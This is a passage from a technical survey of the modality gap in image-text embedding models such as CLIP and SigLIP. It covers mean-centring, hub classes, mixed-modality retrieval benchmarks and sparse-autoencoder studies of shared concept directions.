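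$$x\cdot t=x_\perp\cdot t_\perp+\bar\beta_{\text{img}}\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}+\bar\beta_{\text{img}}\,r_t+\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}\,r_x+r_x r_t.$$

In classification, the image stays fixed and the class prompts vary, so the second and fourth terms are the same for every class and can't change the winner. The third term differs between prompts. Subtracting the average offset from the image changes the score of class $c$ by exactly $-\bar\beta_{\text{img}}\beta_{t_c}$. Suppose the average image position is 0.5, the prompt for "cat" lies at −0.40 and the prompt for "lynx" at −0.34. For every image, the subtraction adds 0.20 to "cat" and 0.17 to "lynx", and this difference of 0.03 is enough to reverse a close decision.

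Offset subtraction lowered accuracy by an average of two points but changed 27% of all predictions. Predictions went from right to wrong for 7.8% of images and from wrong to right for 5.8%. The other changes replaced one wrong label with another.

Rescaling causes a different problem in standard search. Projection leaves a unit vector with length $\sqrt{1-\beta_z^2}$, which is 0.80 for a caption with $\beta_t=-0.6$ and 0.87 for one with $\beta_t=-0.5$. Rescaling them to length one multiplies the first caption's score by 1.25 and the second's by 1.15. The captions furthest from the images therefore gain most, even though the product $\beta_x\beta_t$ had lowered their original scores the most.

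To test this account, Sharma and Saxena multiplied each rescaled score by a power of the length the candidate had before rescaling. For searches from images to texts, their derivation gives the exponent

$$\gamma=1+\frac{|\bar\beta_{\text{img}}|}{|\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}|\,\bar S},$$

where $\bar S$ is the average cosine similarity of matching pairs after projection and rescaling. An exponent of 1 undoes the rescaling, and the extra amount restores some of the lost penalty. Mean Recall had fallen from 0.851 to 0.707, and this correction raised it to 0.844. A single exponent shared by all models and datasets reached 0.841, so the experiment supports the explanation better than it supports the need for this particular formula.

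This argument doesn't cover full mean-centring, which also changes directions at right angles to $v$. Before the final rescaling, however, the algebra is short:

$$(x-\mu_{\text{img}})\cdot(t-\mu_{\text{txt}})=x\cdot t-\mu_{\text{img}}\cdot t-x\cdot\mu_{\text{txt}}+\mu_{\text{img}}\cdot\mu_{\text{txt}}.$$

For a fixed image, only the first two terms vary between texts. The second is the text's average similarity to all images, so centring lowers the score of a prompt that fits every image fairly well. This may be why centring helps classification.

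### Searching images and texts together

Closing the gap has its clearest benefit in mixed search. In *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took collections of text documents and replaced a growing share of them with screenshots of the same text, which changed the documents' modality but not their content. CLIP's NDCG@10 was 0.22 with text only, fell to 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots, and rose to 0.36 when all of them were.

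The few remaining texts caused the collapse at 99%, because a text query scores higher with almost any text than with the right screenshot. Li and colleagues checked this by giving every screenshot a score of zero, which ranks all screenshots below the texts. The resulting curve closely matched CLIP's.

Their remedy, GR-CLIP (for "gap-removed"), is full mean-centring with separate averages for queries, text documents and images. Queries need their own average because they are usually much shorter than documents. The researchers estimated each average from about 10,000 training examples from several datasets, without using the test collections. For a document with both text and a picture, they took a weighted average of the two embeddings. With the original CLIP embeddings, the combined embedding usually did no better than the text or the picture alone, but after centring it did better than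 either.

They also built MixBench, a benchmark in which equal numbers of documents contain only text, only an image, or both. It has four parts, drawn from Wikipedia (Google WIT), COCO, questions about pictured things (OVEN) and news (VisualNews). The NDCG@10 scores were:

| Model | Google WIT | COCO | OVEN | VisualNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.505 | 0.426 | 0.389 | 0.596 |
| The same, centred | 0.648 | 0.656 | 0.465 | 0.754 |
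| SigLIP | 0.546 | 0.327 | 0.372 | 0.385 |
| The same, centred | 0.692 | 0.696 | 0.532 | 0.769 |
| VLM2Vec (Qwen) | 0.632 | 0.753 | 0.412 | 0.734 |

VLM2Vec turns a large vision-language model, which reads images and text in a single network, into an embedding model. Centred SigLIP used about a seventy-fifth of the computation and beat VLM2Vec on every part except COCO, which was in VLM2Vec's training data.

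Sharma and Saxena confirmed that the gap direction causes the sorting by modality. They searched a shared index of images and captions in which only the query's partner from the other modality counted as relevant. NDCG@10 was 0.0002 with the original embeddings and 0.216 after they removed the component along $v$. Deleting the second-strongest direction gave only 0.0013, and deleting a random one changed nothing. Full centring reached 0.242. The test is unusually harsh because the index is full of items from the query's own modality, which can never count as correct. Even so, the low final scores show that removing the averages leaves mixed search far from solved. After full centring, image and text distributions were still distinguishable in 21 of the 23 encoder-dataset combinations.

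### Prompts that attract too many images

Closing the gap can also make a few classes win far too often. In nearest-neighbour search, specialists call an item a hub if it appears among the closest results for an unusually large number of queries. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found a similar effect in classification and derived it for linear correction, a simple method that moves images and texts towards each other. If $g$ is the average image embedding minus the average text embedding, the method replaces $x$ with $x-\alpha g$ and $t_c$ with $t_c+\alpha g$. Before rescaling, the new score is

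$$x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\|g\|^2.$$

For a given image, only the first and third terms depend on the class. The correction therefore gives class $c$ a bonus proportional to

$$b_c=-g\cdot t_c.$$

Since $g$ is a difference between averages, $b_c$ is the prompt's average similarity to the texts minus its average similarity to the images. Prompts that resemble a typical text gain the most, whatever the picture shows.

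Sato and colleagues tested how changing the separation between images and text affects accuracy on ten image classification datasets, using 21 correction strengths from −0.5 to 0.5. A small correction improved accuracy, but at 0.5, where the image and text averages coincide before rescaling, accuracy was 15.1 points lower on average than with no correction. They measured how unevenly predictions were spread over the classes with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every class receives the same number of predictions. Within each dataset, accuracy tended to be lower when the coefficient was higher, with an average rank correlation of −0.92.

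The bias $b_c$ also predicted which classes would become hubs. At strength 0.5, its average rank correlation was 0.74 with the number of images assigned to a class, and 0.78 with the number of images wrongly moved to that class from their correct one. At the worst settings, 33,804 images across the ten datasets went from correctly to incorrectly classified. On average, five classes per dataset received 67% of them, although this is less striking for the two datasets with only ten classes.

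The researchers then subtracted the bonus $\alpha b_c$ from the corrected scores. Predictions became less concentrated in every dataset, and accuracy partly recovered in most. This is good evidence that the bias helps cause the hubs, at least under linear correction. CLIPRefine, which narrows the gap through further training, didn't concentrate predictions in the same way.

A standard remedy for hubs only partly worked. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) replaces the cosine similarity $s$ with

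$$2s(x,t)-r(x)-r(t),$$

where $r(x)$ is the image's average similarity to its ten nearest prompts, and $r(t)$ is the prompt's average similarity to its ten nearest images. It lowers the scores of prompts that are close to many images. With CSLS, the accuracy loss at strength 0.5 was 7.4 points instead of 15.1.

Full mean-centring almost eliminated the effect of correction strength on accuracy. Across the 21 strengths, accuracy varied by an average of 18.5 points before centring and 0.2 points after. Linear correction at 0.5 and centring both make the image and text averages coincide, but linear correction leaves them at the midpoint between the modalities, while centring moves them to the origin. Centring doesn't always improve accuracy. With the original CLIP model, its effect ranged from a loss of 4.2 points on a flower dataset to a gain of 4.1 points on satellite images. The average gain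 of 2.47 points that Sharma and Saxena measured therefore doesn't guarantee a gain on a new dataset.

Sato and colleagues draw conclusions only about classification. In a search over a fixed collection, each item would receive the same kind of bonus, but they didn't measure how that affects the ranking.

### Grouping images with their captions

Search depends only on the order of the scores, but a clustering algorithm can group cat photographs with cat captions only if they are close together. In the example at the start, an image and its caption are each 0.6 away from their shared midpoint, entirely because of the last coordinate. This adds 0.36 to every item's squared distance from the centre of its group, and closing the gap removes that addition.

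Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, tested the effect on a model of videos and captions by shifting the finished embeddings until the gap was zero. Retrieval hardly changed, but V-Measure, which scores how well the clusters match known categories from 0 to 100, rose by 17.5 points.

They also trained models to close the gap by adding two terms to the contrastive loss. One penalises the squared distance between matching items. The other spreads the midpoints of the pairs over the sphere, which keeps the embeddings from collapsing into one place. The results on COCO were:

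| Training | Gap | V-Measure | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, learned temperature | 0.47 | 12.98 | 74.6% |
| Contrastive loss, fixed temperature | 0.12 | 12.99 | 73.2% |
| Contrastive loss with both added terms | 0.03 | 23.63 | 70.3% |

The third model grouped items much better but lost more than four points of Recall@1. The smaller gap may not fully explain the better grouping, because fixing the temperature (second row) removed three quarters of the gap without improving V-Measure. The added terms also changed more than the distance between the averages, such as raising the average similarity of matching pairs from 0.34 to 0.77. The experiment with shifted embeddings is cleaner evidence for the effect of the gap itself.

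Removing the separation doesn't have to worsen retrieval, as the results with xNCE showed. *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (2026) describes small trained layers that turn each embedding into positive numbers adding up to 1. On five image–text and audio–text benchmarks, these layers reduced the distance between the modalities' average embeddings by 97–99% while matching or improving NDCG@10. Since such vectors can all lie close together, which would also shrink this distance, the paper measures the gap relative to the spread within each modality as well.

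### Searching with generated images

Another approach is to avoid comparing text with images at all. Khan, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Category-level Text-to-Image Retrieval Improved*, turned a query such as "dog" into pictures and searched with those. Stable Diffusion generated five images from the prompt "A photo of a dog". DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, then computed embeddings for these images and for the collection. A small attention network combined the five query embeddings into one vector. The final score was a weighted average,

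$$s=(1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{text}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{image}},$$

where $s_{\text{text}}$ is the usual CLIP score between the query and a candidate image, and $s_{\text{image}}$ is the DINOv2 score between the generated images and the candidate. The team trained the attention network and the weight $\lambda$ on about 390,000 generated images, after removing the categories closest to those in the tests.

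They measured mean average precision on 15 datasets. This score is high when all the images of a category rank near the top of the search results.

| Query and encoder | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Text only, CLIP | 62.7 |
| Generated images only, CLIP | 41.4 |
| Generated images only, DINOv2 | 53.7 |
| Text with CLIP and images with DINOv2, equal weights | 61.0 |
| Text with CLIP and images with DINOv2, full method | 67.9 |

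The improvement that Khan and colleagues attribute to bridging the modality gap more likely comes from adding a second, stronger image encoder and a picture of what the category looks like. Searching with generated images inside CLIP compares images only with images, so the gap plays no part, yet it did far worse than searching with text. In ordinary text search, all the candidates are images, so a constant gap can't change their order.

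The errors fit this reading. The method helped separate pigs from guinea pigs, and prairie grouse from ruffed grouse. It failed on hammerhead sharks because the generated sharks lacked the hammer-shaped head. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, the average rose from 70.3 to 72.9, but the scores for car and aircraft models fell slightly. Car and aircraft models often differ in details that a generator may draw incorrectly.

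Generated pictures also helped when the query described a category without naming it, raising CLIP's average from 37.2 to 43.6. For full captions on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, Recall@1 rose from 64.9% to 69.9%. However, every new query requires running an image generator several times before the search can start.

### Embedding models built on vision-language models

Many recent embedding models read both text and images with one large network instead of CLIP's two separate encoders, but this doesn't by itself remove the separation. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) measured a substantial gap between video and text embeddings in Qwen2-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL, even with a prompt that asked the model to summarise its input in one word. The gap was much smaller in LLaVA-NeXT, so its size depends on the base model. Further training on text alone reduced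 the gap in the other three.

Those were general vision-language models. For models trained specifically for search, the best evidence comes from October 2026. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in the Text*, took six benchmarks of document images, such as charts and slides. They turned some documents into written descriptions and others into an image with a short summary, then merged all six collections into one pool. They also tested four collections of natural images with MixBench. The table gives the average NDCG@10, on a scale from 0 to 100:

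| Model | Documents, images only | Documents, mixed | Natural images only | Natural images, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 69.3 | 38.0 |
| The same with GR-CLIP | 47.9 | 36.0 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 | 66.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.5 | 47.2 | 70.5 | 74.4 |
| Trident-Qwen3VL-2B | 80.5 | 73.9 | 69.8 | 76.8 |

On documents, the larger Qwen model lost more than 36 points in the mixed pool. Poor handling of text is an unlikely cause, because *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports that this model performs about as well on text benchmarks as text-only embedding models of similar size. Some of the drop comes from the merged pool, which contains more similar documents, but the Trident model was tested on the same pool and lost fewer than seven points.

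In a second test, Sun and colleagues kept the relevant documents unchanged and added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to a pool of document images. Results became much worse, while adding the same number of irrelevant pictures did little harm. In Jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small, another 2026 model, a misleading text outscored the right document for 53% of queries when that document was an image, compared with 13% when it was text.

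With natural images, both Qwen models scored higher in the mixed pool than with images alone. This rise shows that the severe failure on documents isn't universal, but it doesn't prove that the models treat the modalities equally, because text descriptions of photographs are easier to find with a text query than the photographs themselves. But *MultiHaystack* (2026), which mixes images, videos and documents, found that SigLIP2 and E5-V reached only about 41% Recall@1 in the shared pool, more than 40 points below their results within a single modality.

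Sun and colleagues attribute the corrupted ranking to a "modality preference" in the models' scores rather than to the geometric gap. The two are hard to separate, because the gap in the opening example produces such a preference by raising every score within a modality. But their results show that a constant offset isn't the whole problem, since irrelevant texts still outranked relevant images after GR-CLIP removed the difference between the averages.

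The paper's own method, Trident, changes the training instead. It gives each query three correct answers: an image, a description, and the image with a summary. If training compared images only with images and texts only with texts, adding 0.2 to every text score would leave the loss unchanged, so the model would never learn to make image and text scores comparable. Trident puts all three correct answers and the wrong answers into one softmax, where such an offset raises the loss.

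The average similarity of matching documents varied with the modalities compared, with a standard deviation of 0.055 in Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B and 0.004 in the Trident model. Most of the improvement on mixed documents came from the balanced training data. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B scored 40.1 on them, a version of the method trained on the same balanced data without the shared softmax scored 66.4, and the full method scored 73.9.

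## Whether images and text share concept directions

Subtracting each modality's average embedding brings the image and text regions together, but the direction for "red" may still differ between photographs and captions. If the directions match, a search engine can learn "red" from captions and add it to a photograph's embedding. Otherwise, part of the added vector moves the query in a direction that has no meaning for images.

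SpLiCE (Bhalla et al., 2024), an early method, assumes that images and text share concept directions. It rewrites an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed list, each named after a word. The weights can't be negative, so the result reads like a set of tags. But many directions on the list are similar, and one can stand in for another. In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) describe how SpLiCE can rebuild the embedding of a tiger image from "tiger" and give "animal" a weight of zero. They tested SpLiCE on photographs of objects, using 174 concepts from its word list. When an image showed a concept, the weight of that concept's word was zero 92.7% of the time on average. SpLiCE used only about 13 words per image in this test, so it had to omit many that fit.

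Sparse autoencoders learn their directions from the embeddings instead of taking them from a word list, so researchers can use them to check whether images and captions share the same directions. Three studies have done this and reached different conclusions.

### Directions that respond to one modality

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of COCO images and captions from four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. For each dictionary direction $k$ they calculated a modality score,

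$$M_k=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[h_k]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[h_k]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[h_k]},$$

where $h_k$ is the direction's coefficient and the averages run over images and texts. A direction with an average coefficient of 0.09 for images and 0.01 for texts scores 0.9. A score of 1 means that only images activate it, and 0 means that only texts do.

In all four models, most directions had scores close to 0 or 1. Some scored near 0.5, but they were weak. Unimodal directions, which respond almost entirely to images or almost entirely to text, accounted for nearly all the energy, measured as each direction's average coefficient over the dataset. Specialists call this a modality split, meaning that a concept such as "surfboard" has one dictionary direction for photographs and another for captions.

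A photograph and its caption can still be similar if their separate directions point roughly the same way. To find such pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined the bridge score of directions $i$ and $j$:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[h_i^{\text{img}}\,h_j^{\text{txt}}\big]\,(d_i\cdot d_j).$$

The average runs over matching image–caption pairs, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two directions. The score is high when images tend to activate $i$ while their captions activate $j$, and the two directions are close. If a surfing photograph has a coefficient of 0.5 on one direction, its caption has 0.4 on another, and the directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, this pair of directions contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the dot product of the two embeddings. Leaving aside constant terms, the bridge scores add up to the average dot product of the reconstructed pairs, so each score measures how much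 one pair of concepts contributes to the model's image–text similarity.

High scores often linked one direction to many. An image direction for surfboards, for example, was connected to a whole cluster of caption directions.

Many of the unimodal directions also separated images from text poorly. When the researchers projected embeddings onto each direction and used the result to classify their modality, some directions worked almost perfectly, but a substantial number performed close to chance. It seems contradictory that only images would activate a direction on which images and texts have similar projections.

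This happens because BatchTopK sets coefficients below a cut-off to zero. Suppose surfing photographs score 0.30 on a direction before this step, surfing captions score 0.24, and the cut-off is 0.27. The direction will be active for every photograph and no caption, although the scores differ by only 0.06. A modality score near 0 or 1 can therefore exaggerate a small difference in the embeddings.

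### How reproducible the directions are

To see whether their dictionaries depended on chance, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings from different random starting points. They used Hungarian matching to pair the directions $d_k$ of one dictionary with the directions $d'_k$ of another, and took the average cosine similarity of the $c$ pairs:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{c}\sum_{k=1}^{c}d_k\cdot d'_{\pi(k)},$$

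where $\pi$ is the pairing. Stability was only 0.16 for all 4,096 directions, but it was 0.92 for the 512 with the highest energy in each run.

The 512 most energetic directions carried about 99% of the total energy. The other 3,584 hardly affect the reconstruction error, so training does little to make them consistent from run to run. Some of these still had a clear meaning, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, while the common directions stood for things like "red" or "two women". The most energetic directions also stayed much the same when the researchers varied the training mixture from five images per text to five texts per image, although the number of image and text directions changed.

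Two SAEs could find the same directions because they share the same biases, so stability doesn't prove that a direction reflects structure in CLIP's embeddings. If the embeddings formed a perfectly round cloud, a dictionary would describe them just as well after any rotation, and its directions would be arbitrary. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a statistical test for structure that a rotation would destroy, and a method for splitting embeddings into concepts when that structure is present. On a dataset where backgrounds gave misleading clues about the labels, removing background concepts from the embeddings raised accuracy on the worst-affected group of images by 22.6%. This supports the idea that some concept directions are real features of the space, but it doesn't settle whether images and captions share them.

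### Training with equal energy

A dictionary that separates images from text may reveal more about the SAE than about CLIP. Different dictionaries can rebuild the same embeddings almost equally well, and ordinary SAE training has no preference for shared directions. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* adds one through the Iso-Energy assumption, which holds that a shared concept has the same average energy in both modalities:

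$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[h_k^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[h_k^2].$$

Energy here means the average squared coefficient. On its own, this condition is weak, since a direction that stood for dogs in photographs and cars in captions could meet it. The training loss is stricter because it compares matching pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}-\beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(h_i^{\text{img}},h_i^{\text{txt}}\big).$$

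$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction loss, and $h_i^{\text{img}}$ and $h_i^{\text{txt}}$ are the full lists of coefficients for image $i$ and its caption. The second term rewards the SAE when the image and caption use the same directions in the same proportions. Its weight $\beta$ is about 0.0001. Much smaller values had almost no effect. Above 0.001, the SAE began to produce meaningless directions that were active for every input, which made the lists more similar.

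The researchers used a matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder (SAE), which chooses the direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on the remainder. They stopped after 20 directions.

They first tested the loss on artificial embeddings with known concepts. In one dataset, each shared concept had almost the same direction in both modalities, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. The activation patterns learned by the ordinary SAE had an average similarity of 0.29 to the true ones, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE. In the other dataset, the two modalities used clearly different directions, and the two SAEs scored about the same, at 0.83 and 0.81. The extra term therefore helped to find shared directions in the first dataset and didn't seem to produce false ones in the second.

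The next test used one million embeddings of web images and captions from LAION for each of six models. The researchers counted a direction as bimodal if images contributed between 5% and 95% of its energy. This range is wide, but most directions were near 0%, 50% or 100%. They then divided the total bridge score of pairs with at least one bimodal direction by the total for pairs with two unimodal directions. A ratio above 1 means that bimodal directions account for most of the image–text similarity. The last two columns give Recall@1 in batches of 256 pairs, using embeddings that the aligned SAE had reconstructed:

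| Model | Bridge ratio, ordinary SAE | Bridge ratio, aligned SAE | Recall@1, all directions | Recall@1, bimodal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 88.2% | 76.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 | 16.02 | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 | 16.58 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 30.7% | 31.3% |

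The ratio rose in every model, while reconstruction stayed almost as accurate. The largest drop was in CLIP ViT-B/32, where the share of variance explained fell from 0.859 to 0.837. But the ratio also depends heavily on the design of the SAE. With a dictionary eight times as large and 50 active directions, a BatchTopK SAE without any alignment term reached a ratio of 2.71 on CLIP, compared with 2.69 for the aligned SAE.

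Removing the unimodal directions cut CLIP's modality gap from 0.72 to 0.04. The paper concludes that this doesn't harm performance. Most of the LAION results fit that conclusion, but the smaller CLIP model lost 12 points there, and all six models lost between 3 and 10 points on COCO, which the SAEs hadn't seen in training. Subtracting the averages instead raised the smaller CLIP model's Recall@1 on LAION slightly, to 89.8%, but left the image and text distributions almost as different as before.

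The strongest unimodal directions were near-copies of each other. The text directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. No two were ever active together, but almost every text activated one of them, so they effectively label embeddings as text. This may explain part of the earlier result, in which unimodal directions held nearly all the energy. If such labels also held much of the energy in the SAEs trained by Papadimitriou and colleagues, weighting by energy mainly measured the modality gap. Consistent with this, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the directions that best separated images from text tended to have very high energy.

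### One concept with two directions

When one SAE is trained on both images and text, its design determines whether a concept gets one direction or two. To avoid this problem, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one SAE on images and another on text. They treated an image direction and a text direction as the same concept if their coefficients rose and fell together across matching image-text pairs. They then measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between the two directions.

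Concepts with more strongly correlated coefficients had closer directions, but even at correlations of 0.8 or more, the distances didn't cluster near zero. This was true of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2. In one example, an image direction and a text direction both responded to baseball, and their coefficients had a correlation of 0.67, but the directions were 0.42 apart.

Lee and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on these correlations. For 65 of COCO's labelled object categories, they chose the image direction that best separated pictures with the object from pictures without it. They chose a text direction in the same way, using captions that mentioned the object. The average distance between the two directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. They call this mismatch cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

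Some of the distance between matching image and text concepts is likely to be noise from SAE training. Matching concepts were an average of 0.17 apart in two image SAEs with different random starting points, and the same was true of two text SAEs. Between image and text SAEs, the average was 0.56. When the researchers kept only concepts whose image and text directions were both among the most reproducible 5%, it fell to about 0.27. So the modalities seem to differ, but by much less for concepts that an SAE can locate reliably. Those may also be the concepts that CLIP aligns best, since Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training puts more pressure on concepts that occur often.

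They also prove that if a model's matching pairs have an average cosine similarity below 1, at least one concept must have different directions in images and text. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. Real captions leave out much of the picture, as Schrodi and colleagues emphasised, and the missing concepts would lower the similarity even if every direction matched. The measured distances are therefore better evidence than the proof.

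### Shared directions or averages

If the directions differ, the Iso-Energy loss could produce a bimodal direction by averaging an image direction and a text direction. Lee and colleagues worked out when averaging lowers the total loss for a single concept. Let the concept have unit direction $\phi$ in images and $\psi$ in text, with cosine similarity $\rho$. An SAE with a separate direction for each can reconstruct both perfectly, but it gets no alignment reward because the image and the text activate different coefficients.

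The best single direction for both is their average, scaled to length one:

$$w=\frac{\phi+\psi}{\|\phi+\psi\|},\qquad w\cdot\phi=w\cdot\psi=\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

Using $w$ leaves a squared error of $(1-\rho)/2$ for each modality, or $1-\rho$ in total. In the simplified loss that Lee and colleagues analyse, the reward is the weight $\lambda$ times the product of the two coefficients, $\lambda(1+\rho)/2$. Merging lowers the loss when the reward exceeds the error:

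$$\lambda>\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}.$$

At $\rho=0.5$, close to the average for the 65 categories, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Both coefficients are 0.87, and the SAE loses a quarter of each direction's squared length.

The merged direction responds equally to the image and text versions of the concept, so it meets the Iso-Energy condition exactly. Equal energy therefore can't distinguish a direction the two encoders share from an average the SAE has made. The bridge ratio can't either, since it would count the merged direction as bimodal.

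The artificial datasets in the Iso-Energy study don't rule out averaging, because the researchers tested only directions that were practically identical or slightly closer than typical matching embeddings, and nothing in between. Lee and colleagues did test artificial concepts with a cosine similarity of 0.5. As they increased the weight of the Iso-Energy term, the image and text coefficients became more similar, but the SAE recovered the true directions less accurately, which is what averaging would cause.

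However, the threshold of 0.67 is thousands of times larger than the weight of about 0.0001 that the Iso-Energy study used. The comparison is rough because the two losses scale their terms differently, but the calculation suggests that such a small weight should merge only directions that are already almost identical. Yet it raised the bridge ratio of CLIP ViT-B/32 thirteenfold, so the one-concept calculation must leave out something important. One possible factor is the limited number of directions in the dictionary. Lee and colleagues show that an SAE with fewer directions than it needs will merge nearby ones to reduce the reconstruction error, even without an alignment term. When many arrangements rebuild the embeddings almost equally well, a small reward for alignment may be enough to determine which one the SAE learns.

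The two accounts of the geometry are closer than they sound. Let $a$ be the average direction $w$ and $b$ the direction from $\psi$ to $\phi$, also scaled to length one. At $\rho=0.5$,

$$\phi=0.87a+0.5b,\qquad \psi=0.87a-0.5b.$$

The image and text directions are 60 degrees apart, but each can also be described as a shared direction plus a part specific to images or text. A dictionary could represent them either way without error. The shared part accounts for 75% of the squared length of each.

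For search, it matters whether the image-text difference $b$ is the same for every concept. If it is, the difference is just the modality gap and a simple shift removes it, but if it varies, no single shift can align all the concepts. The near-identical unimodal directions in the Iso-Energy study suggest that much of the difference is constant. But the SAEs of Lee and colleagues include constant terms that can absorb such an offset, and the image and text directions still differed. CLIP's bimodal directions are probably best understood as the common part of two related directions, not as evidence that both encoders use the same one.

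SAE directions can also become more consistent across modalities without a loss term that compares images with text. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes image patches and words in one network. An ordinary SAE direction for a park bench might also respond to patches of grass. To prevent this, they grouped neighbouring patches that attend to each other and added a penalty that favours directions that are active across one whole group and inactive in others.

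The penalty applied only to image patches. At one layer, the overlap between a direction's active patches and the object it stood for rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Agreement between the directions' image and text meanings, as judged by a language model, also improved by about 3% on average. The effect is small, and this network is very different from CLIP's two separate encoders, but the result suggests that some apparent disagreement between modalities comes from untidy image concepts.

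### Searching with dictionary coefficients

Lee and colleagues used their separate image and text dictionaries for retrieval by pairing the directions after training. They applied Hungarian matching to the correlations between image and text coefficients, then renumbered the text directions to match their image partners, without changing the directions themselves. They then searched by comparing coefficients instead of the original embeddings.

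On 29 of the 65 COCO categories, this procedure paired the same image and text directions that the labels had picked out. A shared SAE used one direction for both modalities on 16 categories, and adding the Iso-Energy loss raised this to 18. The retrieval results, with 32 active directions per embedding, were:

| Model | Shared SAE | Shared SAE with Iso-Energy loss | Separate SAEs, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
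| *COCO, image-to-text Recall@1* | | | |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 6.1% | 4.7% | 16.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18.2% | 16.8% | 22.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 8.9% | 9.2% | 21.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 26.5% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
| *ImageNet, top-1 accuracy* | | | |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.7% | 13.0% | 25.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 38.9% | 39.4% | 35.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.7% | 18.9% | 29.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 50.9% | 50.3% | 42.4% |

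Separate dictionaries helped the smaller models most. In the largest OpenCLIP model, they made almost no difference to Recall@1 and lowered classification accuracy by more than eight points. This fits the Iso-Energy results, where the same model had the highest bridge ratio even with an ordinary SAE, and removing its unimodal directions did not reduce recall on LAION. Image and text directions may therefore be more similar in larger models, although Lee and colleagues still found differences in all the large models they examined.

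All of these scores are low because a short list of coefficients discards much of the embedding. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* reports a COCO Recall@1 of 71% for the original CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings. That score averages both search directions and uses only 256 candidates per query, so it isn't directly comparable with the 16.0% in the table. But in the same small test, rebuilding the embeddings from 20 directions lowered Recall@1 to 53% before the researchers removed any concepts. The original embeddings are therefore the better choice when only search quality matters, while the coefficients help show which concepts led to a match.

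One-to-one matching may also be too strict. In a separate comparison with one training run per method, one-to-one matching gave a Recall@1 of 18.7%, while rotating one set of coefficients onto the other gave 25.5%. Rotation lets each text concept correspond to a mixture of image concepts. This is consistent with the bridge scores, which often linked one image direction to several text directions. However, the rotated coefficients no longer stand for individual concepts.

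### Adding concepts to a query

A user might want to start from a photograph and change one thing about it. The Iso-Energy study gives the example of a ruby and the text "is not red but blue", where the search should find a sapphire. The simplest query adds the embedding of the text, $\Delta$, to the embedding of the photograph:

$$Q=I_{\text{ruby}}+\Delta.$$

But $\Delta$ also contains directions that only mark it as text, so $Q$ ends up in a region with no photographs. The researchers therefore rebuilt $\Delta$ from only its bimodal directions before adding it.

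They tested this on FashionIQ, a collection of clothing photographs paired with descriptions of how the desired item differs from the one pictured. To see how unusual the queries were, they tried to distinguish them from real image embeddings by their distance to nearby images. With SigLIP 2, accuracy was 99% for the simple queries and 61% for the filtered ones, where guessing would give 50%. Retrieval improved only slightly, with the average of Recall@10 and Recall@50 rising from 78.7% to 79.8% for SigLIP 2 and from 68.1% to 68.3% for CLIP ViT-B/32.

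The small change in retrieval is unsurprising, because a text-only direction that is equally similar to every image can't change how the images rank, and neither can a constant modality gap. Filtering out text-only directions matters more when the edited vector has to resemble a real image embedding.

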